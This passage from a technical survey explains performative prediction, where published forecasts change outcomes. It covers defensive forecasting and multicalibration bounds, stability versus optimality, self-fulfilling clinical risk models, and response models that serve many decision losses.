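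In some cases this is enough to find a self-consistent forecast. In the concert example, where g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecast p misses by 0.2 − 0.5p on average. Suppose a promoter uses K29 with the kernel 1 + pp′ to forecast a long series of similar concerts. The average miss goes to zero, so the average forecast approaches 0.4. The average of p(0.2 − 0.5p) also goes to zero, so the average of p² approaches 0.16. Numbers with a mean of 0.4 and a mean square of 0.16 have zero variance, so almost all the forecasts end up close to 0.4. The promoter doesn't need to know how many people believe the forecasts, unlike the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model.

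Foster and Hart prove a more general result. If the reaction function is continuous and stays fixed, then any procedure that is smoothly calibrated against an agent who sees the forecasts must produce approximately self-consistent forecasts most of the time. Perdomo and Recht give a kernel that achieves smooth calibration, with total errors of order √T.

### From a sequence of rules to one predictor

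After n rounds the forecaster has used n rules, f_1 to f_n, but the district wants a single predictor. Perdomo uses a standard conversion, which picks one of the n rules uniformly at random for each new pupil and announces its forecast. In the example, the first five rules gave 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, so after five rounds the resulting predictor announces 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

The argument bounds the expected error of the random predictor in three steps. First, a pupil reacts to the number she receives and not to the rule that produced it, so the random predictor's expected error is the average of the expected errors of the n rules. Second, the forecaster fixed rule f_i before pupil i arrived, so that pupil's error is an unbiased estimate of the rule's expected error. The differences between the estimates and the expected errors behave like winnings in a series of fair bets,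 and by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality they rarely add up to much more than √n. Third, the online guarantee bounds the sum of the observed errors.

Averaging the n forecasts instead of picking one would not give a calibrated forecast. In the lottery for pupils at a school with a cut-off of 0.6, the average of the announced numbers is just under 0.6. Announcing that average to everyone would get every pupil a tutor, and 80% would graduate.

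Perdomo's Theorem 3.4 puts these steps together. For tests with values between −1 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data collected,

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n) for every c in C,

where y is the outcome that the announced p brings about. The random predictor is therefore performatively multicalibrated. With K29 and a finite collection of tests, the first term is √(|C|/n).

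With 20 tests and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.045 and 0.098 at n = 10,000, so their total is about 0.14. At n = 1,000,000, the total falls to about 0.014. Each further tenfold gain in accuracy requires a hundred times as many pupils. Perdomo points out that no method can improve on this dependence on n in general, because estimating an ordinary coin's bias is a special case of the problem.

These bounds are weaker for the average error within a small group, because the expectation is over all pupils, including those for whom the test equals zero. For a group containing a tenth of the pupils, a bound of 0.014 guarantees only that the average error within the group is below 0.14. The bounds are worst cases, and a real district would probably do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

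The first term is different for richer collections. For suitably bounded linear functions of the features, it is √(2/n), regardless of the number of features. For functions that combine up to s of d yes-or-no features at a time, a class that includes decision trees of depth s, it is 10√(d^s/n). Even with a million pupils, this term is 0.2 when 20 features are combined in pairs.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. Perdomo counts about n²|C| steps in total, because round t uses all the earlier rounds. When the feature vector is short enough to write out, Perdomo and Recht avoid this by storing the running total R_t and updating it after each outcome. R_{i−1} is also enough to reconstruct rule f_i, so a predictor built from a million rounds with 20 tests can be stored as a million lists of 20 numbers.

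### What the theorem does and doesn't assume

The theorem doesn't require people to react smoothly to the forecast. Earlier algorithms in performative prediction typically assumed that the distribution of outcomes changes gradually with the forecast, which rules out schools that use cut-offs. K29 only needs S_t to be continuous so that it can find where S_t crosses zero, and this continuity comes from the kernel, which the forecaster chooses.

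At a school with a cut-off of 0.6, K29 with the kernel 1 + pp′ comes to approximate the lottery, although no one computes the lottery's odds. Forecasts at or above the cut-off are too high on average, which pushes later forecasts down. Forecasts below it lead the school to provide a tutor and are too low on average, which pushes later forecasts up. As A and B grow, each error changes the next forecast less, so the forecasts cluster more closely on both sides of 0.6.

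This freedom from smoothness is specific to averages of probabilities. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. If the strength of the reaction, L, is below 1, the number of samples needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is a hundredfold at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no procedure can reach the stated probability without making the sets trivially large. The paper warns against reading Perdomo's theorem as evidence that useful statements of uncertainty are always possible. A forecast that gives everyone 0.5 can be calibrated, but a prediction set is useful only if it rules out some outcomes.

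Perdomo's theorem needs several assumptions. Outcomes must lie in a known interval but need not be yes-or-no, so exam scores would qualify after rescaling. For K29, the tests must be continuous in p. The pupils must come from a fixed distribution, and the response may depend only on a pupil's features and her own forecast, in a way that doesn't change over time.

The assumptions about pupils and their responses are needed only for the conversion to a single predictor. The online guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who continues to run K29 keeps the accumulated errors small even if a budget cut halves the tutoring, or if one person's forecast affects another's outcome, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note happens in car navigation. A district that freezes the predictor loses this protection. The guarantee also covers the run as a whole, so it can hold even when recent forecasts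 are poor, if the earlier record is long and accurate. Foster and Hart's procedure uses only a fixed number of recent rounds, which is one way to limit the influence of old data.

### The cost of learning in public

The main drawback is that forecasts must be published while the forecaster is still learning. The first pupils are the training data, and their forecasts can be absurd. If the first five people in the worked example had been pupils at a school with a cut-off of 0.6, the first and fourth would have gone without a tutor because of forecasts based on almost no data.

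The random predictor also still uses these early rules, since it is as likely to pick rule 1 as rule n. A district could leave out the first tenth of the rules with only a modest increase in the error bound. The total error over the remaining rounds is at most the sum of the bounds at the start and end of that stretch, so the first term of K29's bound grows by a factor of about 1.5 and the second by about 5%. Two identical pupils may still receive different forecasts.

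Learning in public also assumes that people in the learning phase react like those who come later. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when they don't. In its worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-negating in the wider population, so the forecaster's good record in the sample is misleading about the population. A pilot scheme with unusually attentive counsellors could easily run into this problem. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

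K29 uses each round's outcome to make the next forecast, but a school may wait years to learn whether a pupil graduates, and may never find out for some pupils who move away. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, give what they describe as the first online multicalibration algorithms for outcomes that are delayed or censored (not always observed). Their method combines any standard online learning algorithm with a solver for a certain kind of inequality, and K29 is one special case. To handle delays, the forecaster uses a learning algorithm designed for them.

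### Better rates, and which of them survive publication

K29's √T rate can't be improved as a function of T, but its dependence on the number of tests can. Perdomo and Recht use a version of defensive forecasting that weights each test exponentially in its accumulated error to compete with a panel of experts. The same method works for calibration if the quantity to control for each test c is λc(x, p)(y − p) − λ²/8, along with the same quantity for −c. Their condition then holds by the inequality they use for squared loss. Choosing λ = √(8 log(2|C|)/T) keeps every test's total error below √(T log(2|C|)/2).

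The difference is large when there are many tests. With 10,000 tests and a million rounds, K29's term in Theorem 3.4 is 0.1, and the new term is about 0.002. The theorem's second term is 0.014 in both cases, so the total falls from about 0.11 to 0.016. The forecasts are still deterministic and the outcomes may still depend on them, so the conversion to a single predictor works as before.

Other recent improvements do not transfer as directly. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends K29 to outcomes with many components, such as rainfall in all 50 US states, and to tests that are discontinuous in the forecast. The total error still grows as √T, and the computation per round grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The algorithm finds a probability distribution over forecasts and draws from it, rather than finding a single forecast at a crossing point.

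This randomisation makes the algorithm fast. With continuous tests, a suitable single forecast exists, but finding it is computationally intractable in general when outcomes have many components. The guarantee for the randomised forecast assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on which number is drawn. A published forecast violates this assumption, because the school reacts to the number it sees. The problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no outcomes with continuous tests, because a single crossing point gives a suitable forecast. For forecasts of many outcomes at once, a fast method that allows for reactions to the announced numbers would need a further argument.

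The same caution applies to binned multicalibration, a stricter notion that adds up the sizes of the errors at each forecast value separately. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) reports that the best algorithms for it have total errors of order T^(2/3) after T rounds, growing only slowly with the number of groups. After a million rounds, an average error of order T^(2/3)/T is around 0.01, compared with 0.001 for √T/T. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that matches the T^(2/3) rate in the worst case and improves to about √T when outcomes are drawn from a stable random process. If the process changes abruptly between J stable stretches, the rate is about √(JT). A forecaster whose numbers are public can't count on any of these rates, because an agent who reads each forecast before acting, like Foster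 and Hart's, can defeat every algorithm under the binned notion.

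## What calibration after publication guarantees

If the outcome y is binary and the forecast p is performatively multicalibrated with respect to a collection C of test functions, none of the corresponding tests can distinguish the real outcomes from simulated outcomes ỹ that equal 1 with probability p. This follows from the equivalence between multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability, which does not depend on how y came about and so still holds when the forecast influences the outcome. As Perdomo remarks, someone looking at the data might conclude that the forecast had no influence and was simply very good.

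Two hospitals can have identical records for different reasons. At one, patients have a disease that nobody can treat, and 90% of them die. At the other, a treatment would cut the death rate to 40%, but doctors withhold it from anyone whose forecast risk of death is 0.8 or more. Both hospitals forecast a 0.9 risk of death for these patients, and 90% of them die. Features, forecasts and deaths have the same distribution in both sets of records, so no test on the records can tell the hospitals apart.

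King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, see a distinctive fault in self-fulfilling prophecies. A prediction that comes true gives no error signal, so any mistake behind it stays hidden and nobody has to answer for the result. Their main example is the Oak School experiment of 1968, in which psychologists told teachers that certain children were about to "bloom" intellectually. The psychologists had picked about a fifth of the school at random, and eight months later those children had gained more IQ points than the others. King and Mertens also cite a later review that warns against overstating such effects. Because the children were chosen at random, their greater gains could be attributed to the prediction itself. If the school had published real forecasts, the same gains would have been taken as evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

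### From calibration to stability

Perdomo proves that a forecast of this kind is also performatively stable under the squared loss ½(q − y)², where q is the prediction and y the outcome. This means that no rival does better on the outcomes the forecast produced. The collection C has to contain the test p − ½ and, for each rival rule h in a class H, the test h(x) − ½. If the forecast passes all these tests with tolerance ε, no rival in H beats it by more than 2ε.

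The proof starts from the fact that y² = y when y is 0 or 1, so

½(q − y)² = ½q² + (½ − q)y.

Only the last term contains y. Replacing real outcomes by simulated ones, which equal p on average, therefore lowers the expected loss by E[(½ − q)(y − p)]. If q is the forecast p, this is minus the error on the test p − ½. If q is a rival's prediction h(x), it is minus the error on the test h(x) − ½. Either way its size is at most ε. The argument then takes three steps:

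1. The forecast's loss on real outcomes is at most its loss on simulated outcomes plus ε.
2. On simulated outcomes p is the true probability, so no prediction does better than p. A rival's expected loss is higher by exactly ½(h(x) − p)².
3. The rival's loss on simulated outcomes is at most its loss on real outcomes plus ε.

Put together,

E[½(p − y)²] ≤ E[½(p − ỹ)²] + ε ≤ E[½(h(x) − ỹ)²] + ε ≤ E[½(h(x) − y)²] + 2ε.

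Simulated outcomes explain why the result holds, but one can also get it by expanding the square:

E[½(h(x) − y)²] − E[½(p − y)²] = ½E[(h(x) − p)²] − E[(h(x) − p)(y − p)].

The last term is the difference between two test errors, so it is at most 2ε. This argument doesn't need y to be 0 or 1, so it also applies to exam scores. For other losses on graded outcomes, Perdomo says the forecaster would have to predict several statistics of the outcome instead of only its average.

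None of the required tests jumps as p changes, so the lottery at the school with a cut-off of 0.6 counts as stable, even though no single forecast is correct there. About 60% of the pupils graduate, so the lottery's squared error (without the factor ½) is close to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A rival that forecasts h for everyone would score 0.24 + (h − 0.6)².

Stability is relative to H, the class of rival rules, and a larger class makes it a stronger guarantee. The forecast of 0.62 for pupils at schools with different cut-offs has a squared error of 0.236, the lowest possible for a single number on those outcomes. A rule that distinguished schools by cut-off would predict 0.8 at those with the higher cut-offs and 0.5 elsewhere, for an error of 0.214. If H contains that rule, the forecast of 0.62 fails the matching test and isn't stable.

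*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no-regret online learning in general leads to a form of stability, again with no assumptions about how people respond. The result also covers the case where the effects of earlier predictions linger.

### A stable forecast that is nearly the worst

Performative optimality is a stricter requirement, because it judges each rival by the outcomes that the rival itself would bring about. Perdomo's coin-toss example shows how far calibrated forecasts can be from optimal. In it, an event has probability g(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 for forecasts above that. As with the school lottery, choosing between 0.5 and 0.5 + α with equal probability passes any continuous test once α is small enough. The squared error is about 0.25, since the event happens about half the time and the forecast is always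 about a half.

A constant forecast p has a squared error of g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p², which works out as

0.01 + 0.98p − p² for p ≤ 0.5, and −0.01 + 1.02p − p² for p > 0.5.

The expected squared error is 0.01 at p = 0 and at p = 1. A forecaster who announced 0 would be wrong 1% of the time, because the announcement would make the event unlikely. The calibrated lottery therefore has 25 times the error of the best available forecast.

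The lottery only approximately maximizes the risk. Perdomo describes it as the maximizer on the ground that the curve peaks at p = 0.5, but the first expression peaks at p = 0.49 and the second at p = 0.51. Both peaks are 0.2501, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. This gap of 0.0001 doesn't shrink with α, so the theorem is off by that much for this map.

The conclusion still holds, and a simpler map gives it exactly. Let g(p) = p, so the event happens with the probability the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then self-consistent and passes all bounded tests, including discontinuous ones. The expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1.

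Without features, no constant forecast explains any of the variance in outcomes, so Perdomo's point that the calibrated forecast explains none also applies to the optimal ones. With the 0.01 map, announcing 0 gives outcomes with a variance of 0.0099 and a squared error of 0.01. The forecaster gains by reducing the variance, which is steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense. The optimal forecast of 0 isn't stable, because a rival that predicted 0.01 on the same outcomes would have a squared error of 0.0099.

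Perdomo concludes that online calibration algorithms naturally lead to stability, not optimality. These algorithms check a forecast against the outcomes it produced, which don't show what would have happened under a different forecast. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) notes that methods for finding optimal predictors need much stricter conditions, such as assumptions that make the performative risk convex. In the 0.01 map, the risk has two humps and is lowest at the two ends, so it is not convex. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* leaves open which natural settings would make stable and optimal predictors coincide.

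### A patient with two correct forecasts

Announcing 0 and announcing 1 have the same squared error in the 0.01 map, but one makes the event very rare and the other makes it nearly certain. This difference matters a great deal if the event is a death.

Return to the hospital with the effective treatment. A patient dies with probability 0.9 untreated and 0.4 treated, and doctors withhold treatment if the forecast risk is 0.8 or more. So

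g(p) = 0.4 if p < 0.8, and g(p) = 0.9 if p ≥ 0.8.

Predictions of 0.4 and 0.9 are both self-consistent, and each passes every possible test. Choosing between them at random, with any probabilities, also passes, because each prediction is correct whenever the forecaster announces it. Calibration is therefore compatible with any death rate from 40% to 90%.

Squared error ranks the forecast of 0.9 above the forecast of 0.4, with errors of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The forecast of 0.9 is even performatively optimal under this loss, because no other forecast has a lower error on the outcomes it produces. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would prefer it, even though it leads to 50 more deaths in every 100 patients. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking (0.33 against 0.67), because it also favors forecasts that make outcomes easy to predict. A steering loss that counts deaths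 reverses the ranking, with a loss of 0.4 for the forecast of 0.4 and 0.9 for the forecast of 0.9.

In practice, the hospital's past treatment decisions usually determine which forecast it gets. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, observe that developers build most clinical prediction models from records in which some patients had already received the treatment. If the hospital used to treat a share s of these patients, its records show a death rate of 0.9 − 0.5s. If s is a fifth or less, a model that learns this rate forecasts 0.8 or more. The doctors then stop treating anyone, 90% of the patients die, and the next update raises the forecast to 0.9. If the hospital used to treat half its patients, the model starts at 0.65, the doctors treat everyone, and the next update lowers the forecast to 0.4. After either update, the forecast is correct and stays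 correct.

### What a user can infer

A user who trusts the calibration can work out the expected loss under the current policy. Let L(x, p, y) be the user's loss when someone with features x and forecast p has outcome y. The user computes p · L(x, p, 1) + (1 − p) · L(x, p, 0) for each person. On average this differs from the true loss by

E[(L(x, p, 1) − L(x, p, 0))(y − p)],

which is small if C contains the test function L(x, p, 1) − L(x, p, 0). A hospice manager told that 100 patients each have a forecast of 0.9 can plan for about 90 deaths. She can also compare staffing plans, provided her choice doesn't affect who dies or how the doctors act.

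The doctor can't use the forecast this way to decide on treatment, because that decision depends on the death rate with treatment. The forecast of 0.9 would be equally correct whether that rate were 0.4, 0.9 or 1.

We can't even tell from a predictor's calibration whether treatment helps or harms. *2-Step Agent* (2026) shows this with a model in which the outcome is Y = X + N·A plus noise, where X is a feature, A is the amount of treatment and N is its effect. Higher outcomes are better. Past doctors gave treatment without regard to X, at an average level μ, so the best prediction from X alone is X + Nμ. This prediction is X + 1 both when treatment helps (N = 1, μ = 1) and when it harms (N = −1, μ = −1), and it is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

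In the same example, a decision-maker learns from the predictor. She correctly believes that the treatment's average effect is 1 and plans to use it. She then misinterprets a calibrated prediction because she is mistaken about how much treatment earlier patients received, and she drops the treatment. This lowers the expected outcome by 1. If the developer discloses the historical average μ, the same prediction leads her to the right choice.

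Other work on clinical models seems to suggest the opposite. According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), a calibrated model does no harm on average compared with treating everyone or treating no one. Harm is measured here by net benefit, which adds a point for each treated patient who has the predicted event and subtracts an amount set by the treatment threshold t for each treated patient who doesn't. In a calibrated model, patients above the threshold have an event rate of at least t, so treating them adds at least as much as it subtracts.

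Net benefit, however, holds each patient's outcome fixed and accounts for the effect of treatment only through t, a number the user supplies. If the treatment works differently in patients with high and low forecasts, the guarantee is a poor guide to how many survive. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* adds that a model that does no harm overall can still harm subgroups, and that developers can rarely establish calibration at every forecast value, because with numerical features many patients have a forecast that nobody else shares.

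### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients and still look good afterwards. Their measure of looking good is discrimination, or how well the forecasts separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The usual number for it is the AUC (area under the curve). Pick at random one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't. The AUC is the probability that the first had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half.

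One example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A medical center that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth and treats only the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors don't live as long, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors are also the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the center ends up treating the patients who benefit least.

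An invented example shows what happens to the AUC. Half the patients have one kind of tumor and half have the other. The center treats patients whose forecast survival is above 0.5.

| Tumor | Forecast survival | Survival when everyone got treatment | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast-growing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withdrawing the treatment widened the gap between the two groups, so a center that monitored only the AUC would count this as a success.

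The formal results assume a deliberately simple setting in which treatment, outcome and feature each take two values, so the feature divides patients into two groups. The old policy treated everyone or no one. The new policy treats patients whose forecast of the outcome (survival in one setting, a heart attack in another) is above a threshold, which means one group is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients doesn't change. van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group has worse outcomes than before. They prove that the model is self-fulfilling if treatment doesn't lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group. This holds whatever the model's AUC on historical data, so strong validation results don't rule it out.

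In this setting the policy changes for only one group. Someone who knows the old policy can therefore tell from the direction of the AUC whether deployment helped or harmed:

| Who gets treatment now | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
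| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A rising AUC is a bad sign in half of these cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose the table for assessing models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation, and advise against relying on it for new ones.

The 2023 preprint of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* also reports a numerical experiment that tested whether the harmful cases need extreme conditions. Its settings included treatment effects with odds ratios from 1/2.5 to 2.5 and feature frequencies of 20% and 50%. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at moderate treatment effects and without strong differences in effect between groups. In some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The experiment used no patient data, so it can't show how often such models occur in hospitals.

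### Models calibrated before and after deployment

Checking calibration after deployment would have revealed the radiotherapy error. The model forecasts 0.4 for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% of them survive. The usual response is to refit the model. It then forecasts 0.2, which is correct because the patients still get no treatment. Given the center's threshold, 0.2 is the only self-consistent forecast. Any forecast above 0.5 would get them treated, but only 40% would survive, so it would be too high. As long as the center keeps its threshold, a calibrated forecast will leave these patients untreated.

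van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a result about models that pass both checks. If a model is calibrated on historical data and is still calibrated after deployment, then for each value of x either the treatment policy hasn't changed or the treatment has no effect. They conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions.

The proof is short. Let π₀(x) and π₁(x) be the old and new policies, equal to 1 for treatment and 0 for none. The change in the outcome rate for patients with features x is

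[π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(y = 1 | x, treated) − P(y = 1 | x, untreated)].

For fast-growing tumors, the change is (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2. A forecast that was right before can still be right now only if the change is zero, so one of the two factors must be zero.

This step needs the forecast to be right for each group separately. In the preprint's proof, the model fits the historical data perfectly and the two groups have different forecasts, so errors in one group can't cancel errors in the other. With more groups, the conclusion can fail. Suppose a hospital has never used a certain treatment, and two equally large groups both have a survival rate and a forecast of 0.5. The new policy treats both, and survival rises to 0.7 in one and falls to 0.3 in the other. Half of all patients with a forecast of 0.5 survive both before and after the change, so the model is calibrated both times even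 though the policy changed survival in both groups. Multicalibration over the two groups would detect the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work features with more than two values, old policies that varied between patients, and new policies that don't use a threshold.

In the setting of the theorem, a forecast that changes treatment for the better must be wrong either on historical data or after deployment. For example, a hospital might have records of a group of patients it never treated, 90% of whom died. If the hospital forecast a 40% risk of death for such patients, its doctors would start treating them and the forecast would come true. But an ordinary validation study would reject the forecast because it contradicts the records. Finding it requires knowing how patients fare under treatment, which a response model estimates.

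If a hospital instead treats patients whose forecast is 0.8 or more, the error appears after deployment. For example, a model trained on untreated patients correctly forecasts a 0.9 risk of death for a group of patients, but the doctors treat them and 40% die. The forecast is now too high by 0.5, entirely because treatment saved lives. Withdrawing the model for inaccuracy would undo this benefit, and so would updating the forecast to 0.4, since the doctors would then stop treating these patients. *Actions Have Consequences* cites earlier work showing that naive updating can make models worse in settings like this.

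According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, monitoring under US Food and Drug Administration and European Medicines Agency guidance mostly means tracking predictive performance. They argue for monitoring changes in treatment and patient outcomes instead. In their view, the best evidence comes from a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients with those of the other caregivers.

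Published replies have been largely supportive. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* collects comments from six researchers, none of whom disputes the mathematics. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at Edinburgh, describes a hospital that reserves intensive rehabilitation after knee surgery for patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, which appears to confirm the prediction. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, calls for human oversight. Oversight would help if the overseer knew how patients fare under the alternative treatment, but a doctor who is given a predicted death risk of 0.9 and sees nine in ten such patients die has no reason to object.

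The main reason for thinking the problem is limited at present comes from Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, who says Britain's National Health Service doesn't use outcome prediction models very widely. He says its decision support mostly accompanies imaging equipment such as MRI scanners, where the issue is less acute. He also summarizes the study as finding that models with good performance and calibration could worsen outcomes. That is true of a model whose calibration was checked only before deployment. In the setting of the theorem, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have made anyone worse off than under the old policy, though the old policy may have been withholding a treatment that works.

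## One response model for many objectives

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the patient's risk with treatment and without it. A calibrated forecast gives at most one of these risks. Kim and Perdomo propose a response model, p̃(x, ŷ), that estimates both. Each user uses their own loss function and, for each person, picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the model.

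### Why there is no circle

Deciding under outcome performativity can look circular. The best decision for a patient depends on the risk of death, but the decision changes that risk, and the new risk seems to require a new decision. The hospital that withheld treatment when the forecast was 0.8 or more repeated this cycle each time it updated its forecast.

A doctor who knows the patient's true risk of death under each decision avoids this problem. The risk is 0.9 without treatment and 0.4 with it, and each number already includes the effect of the decision. The doctor compares the two and treats the patient. The risk is then 0.4, as expected, so the prediction needs no revision.

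In general, a user with loss ℓ(x, ŷ, y) computes

p̃(x, ŷ) · ℓ(x, ŷ, 1) + (1 − p̃(x, ŷ)) · ℓ(x, ŷ, 0)

for each decision ŷ and takes the decision with the smallest result. Call the resulting rule h̃. If p̃ equalled p*, no rule could do better. The performative risk is an average over people, and each person's term depends only on the decision for that person, so minimizing every term minimizes the average. This step relies on the restrictions that define the setting. If one patient's treatment affected another's outcome, the terms could not be minimized one at a time.

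The loss can include the harms of an action, such as a treatment's side effects. Suppose a patient considers the side effects as bad as a probability c of dying. Her expected loss is 0.9 without treatment and 0.4 + c with it, so she should accept treatment if c is below 0.5. A patient with a different c can use the same two predicted probabilities of death, 0.9 and 0.4.

The decision can also be a published number. Consider again the school that tutors a pupil when the forecast is below 0.6, where the pupil graduates with probability 0.8 if tutored and 0.5 if not. Suppose the forecaster can announce any multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1. The response model is then a list of 101 graduation probabilities, which are 0.8 for announcements up to 0.59 and 0.5 for announcements of 0.60 or more. Announcing 0.59 gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.8 × 0.41² + 0.2 × 0.59², or about 0.204. Announcing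 0.6 gives 0.26, and the calibrated lottery gives about 0.24. The most accurate announcement is therefore 0.21 below the true graduation probability. This school has no self-consistent forecast, but it does have a best announcement, because a finite list of expected errors always has a smallest entry.

Perdomo notes that his own setting, with announced numbers and graded outcomes, includes Kim and Perdomo's as a special case, because one can split the interval from 0 to 1 into ranges and attach a decision to each.

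*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes the same problem in the vocabulary of causal inference. Each person has a potential outcome Y(a) for every action a, but only the outcome of the chosen action happens. The user has a utility u(a, y), which is a loss with the sign reversed. In these terms, p*(x, a) is the probability that Y(a) = 1 for someone with features x.

### Users who want opposite outcomes

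In a referendum, let y = 1 if a voter supports the measure and y = 0 otherwise. The campaign for the measure has the loss 1 − y, and the campaign against it has the loss y. Each campaign wants to know which leaflet to send each voter, and ideally both could use the same model.

Kim and Perdomo define a performative omnipredictor with this kind of case in mind. Fix a collection L of losses, a benchmark class H of decision rules and a tolerance ε. Write PR_ℓ for the performative risk under the loss ℓ, and h̃_ℓ for the rule that a user with that loss computes from p̃. The model is a performative omnipredictor if, for every ℓ in L,

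PR_ℓ(h̃_ℓ) ≤ PR_ℓ(h) + ε for every h in H.

They adapted the idea from ordinary prediction, where an omnipredictor is a single forecast that serves many losses.

The definition is demanding because the model must work for each new loss without being retrained. A model built for the "yes" campaign only has to identify the leaflet that wins the most votes. It can be badly wrong about which of the others loses the most, which would make it useless to the "no" campaign.

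Users who want the same outcome can also need different information from the model. Suppose two school districts both want pupils to graduate but pay different amounts for tutoring, so that the loss for each pupil is 1 − y, plus a cost κ if the pupil is tutored. If a pupil graduates with probability 0.6 untutored and 0.8 tutored, tutoring is worthwhile when κ is below 0.2. A model that predicted 0.5 and 0.9 would rank the two decisions correctly, which is enough for a district where tutoring is free. But a district with κ = 0.3 that relied on these predictions would tutor the pupil and have an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.4 without tutoring. To support good decisions for every κ, the model must correctly predict both the sign and the size of tutoring's effect.

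*Actions Have Consequences* describes earlier models in which a prediction affects the outcome only if it misclassifies the person. Those models require someone to choose the desirable outcome before any prediction is made. In outcome performativity, that choice enters only through the user's loss and is not part of Nature, so the same p̃ can serve both campaigns.

The guarantee assumes that one rule decides for each person. If both campaigns send leaflets, a voter's response depends on the pair. One could model the pair as a single decision, but then each campaign's best leaflet would depend on the other's choice, and the definition above doesn't cover that case.

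### An example where averages hide the effect

Kim and Perdomo's example has one feature and one decision, each equal to +1 or −1, and

p*(x, ŷ) = 0.5 + βxŷ.

Suppose β = 0.3, and let x be +1 for younger voters and −1 for older ones, while ŷ is +1 for a leaflet about student fees and −1 for one about pensions. A voter who gets the matching leaflet supports the measure with probability 0.8. A voter who gets the other one is annoyed and supports it with probability 0.2. The "yes" campaign should choose ŷ = x, which wins it 80% of the vote. The "no" campaign should choose ŷ = −x, which lowers support to 20%.

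Now suppose an analyst has records from a trial in which the two age groups were equally large and a coin toss chose each voter's leaflet. The analyst fits a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of support as a + bx + cŷ. Since 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.5, half the voters in each age group support the measure, as do half of those who got each leaflet. The best fit is therefore a = b = c = 0, and the model returns 0.5 for everyone under either decision. More data from the same trial would not change this. Both campaigns face a tie between the leaflets, and if ties go to the fees leaflet, both get 50%.

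The flat model is right on average for each age group and for each leaflet, but it fails on the test function c(x, ŷ) = xŷ, for which the average of xŷ(y − 0.5) is 0.3 rather than 0. If the analyst adds xŷ to the regression as an interaction term, its fitted coefficient is log 4, about 1.39, and the model predicts exactly 0.8 and 0.2.

An analyst who judged the two models by accuracy might leave out the extra term. Adding it reduces the squared error by β², from 0.25 to 0.16 in this example. With β = 0.05, the squared error would fall only from 0.25 to 0.2475, but the share of the vote that the "yes" campaign could win would rise from 50% to 55%.

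### Two conditions on the model

A response model can be useful without matching p* everywhere. Kim and Perdomo's two conditions require only that the losses a user computes from the model match, on average, the losses that would occur.

For a rule h, define the simulated risk

SR_ℓ(h) = E[ℓ(x, h(x), ỹ)], where ỹ ~ Bernoulli(p̃(x, h(x))).

It is the performative risk with Nature replaced by the model. Performative outcome indistinguishability is the condition on the benchmark rules:

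|PR_ℓ(h) − SR_ℓ(h)| ≤ ε for every ℓ in L and every h in H.

Performative decision outcome indistinguishability is the same condition on the rules that users compute from the model itself:

|PR_ℓ(h̃_ℓ) − SR_ℓ(h̃_ℓ)| ≤ ε for every ℓ in L.

Under the steering loss 1 − y, both require the success rate that the model predicts for a rule to be within ε of the rate the rule would achieve.

The flat model of the referendum shows why the condition on benchmark rules matters. A campaign that uses it sends everyone the fees leaflet, expects 50% support and gets 50%, so the model is correct for the rule the campaign follows. But the model also predicts 50% for the rule ŷ = x, which would win 80%, so the campaign never finds that better rule.

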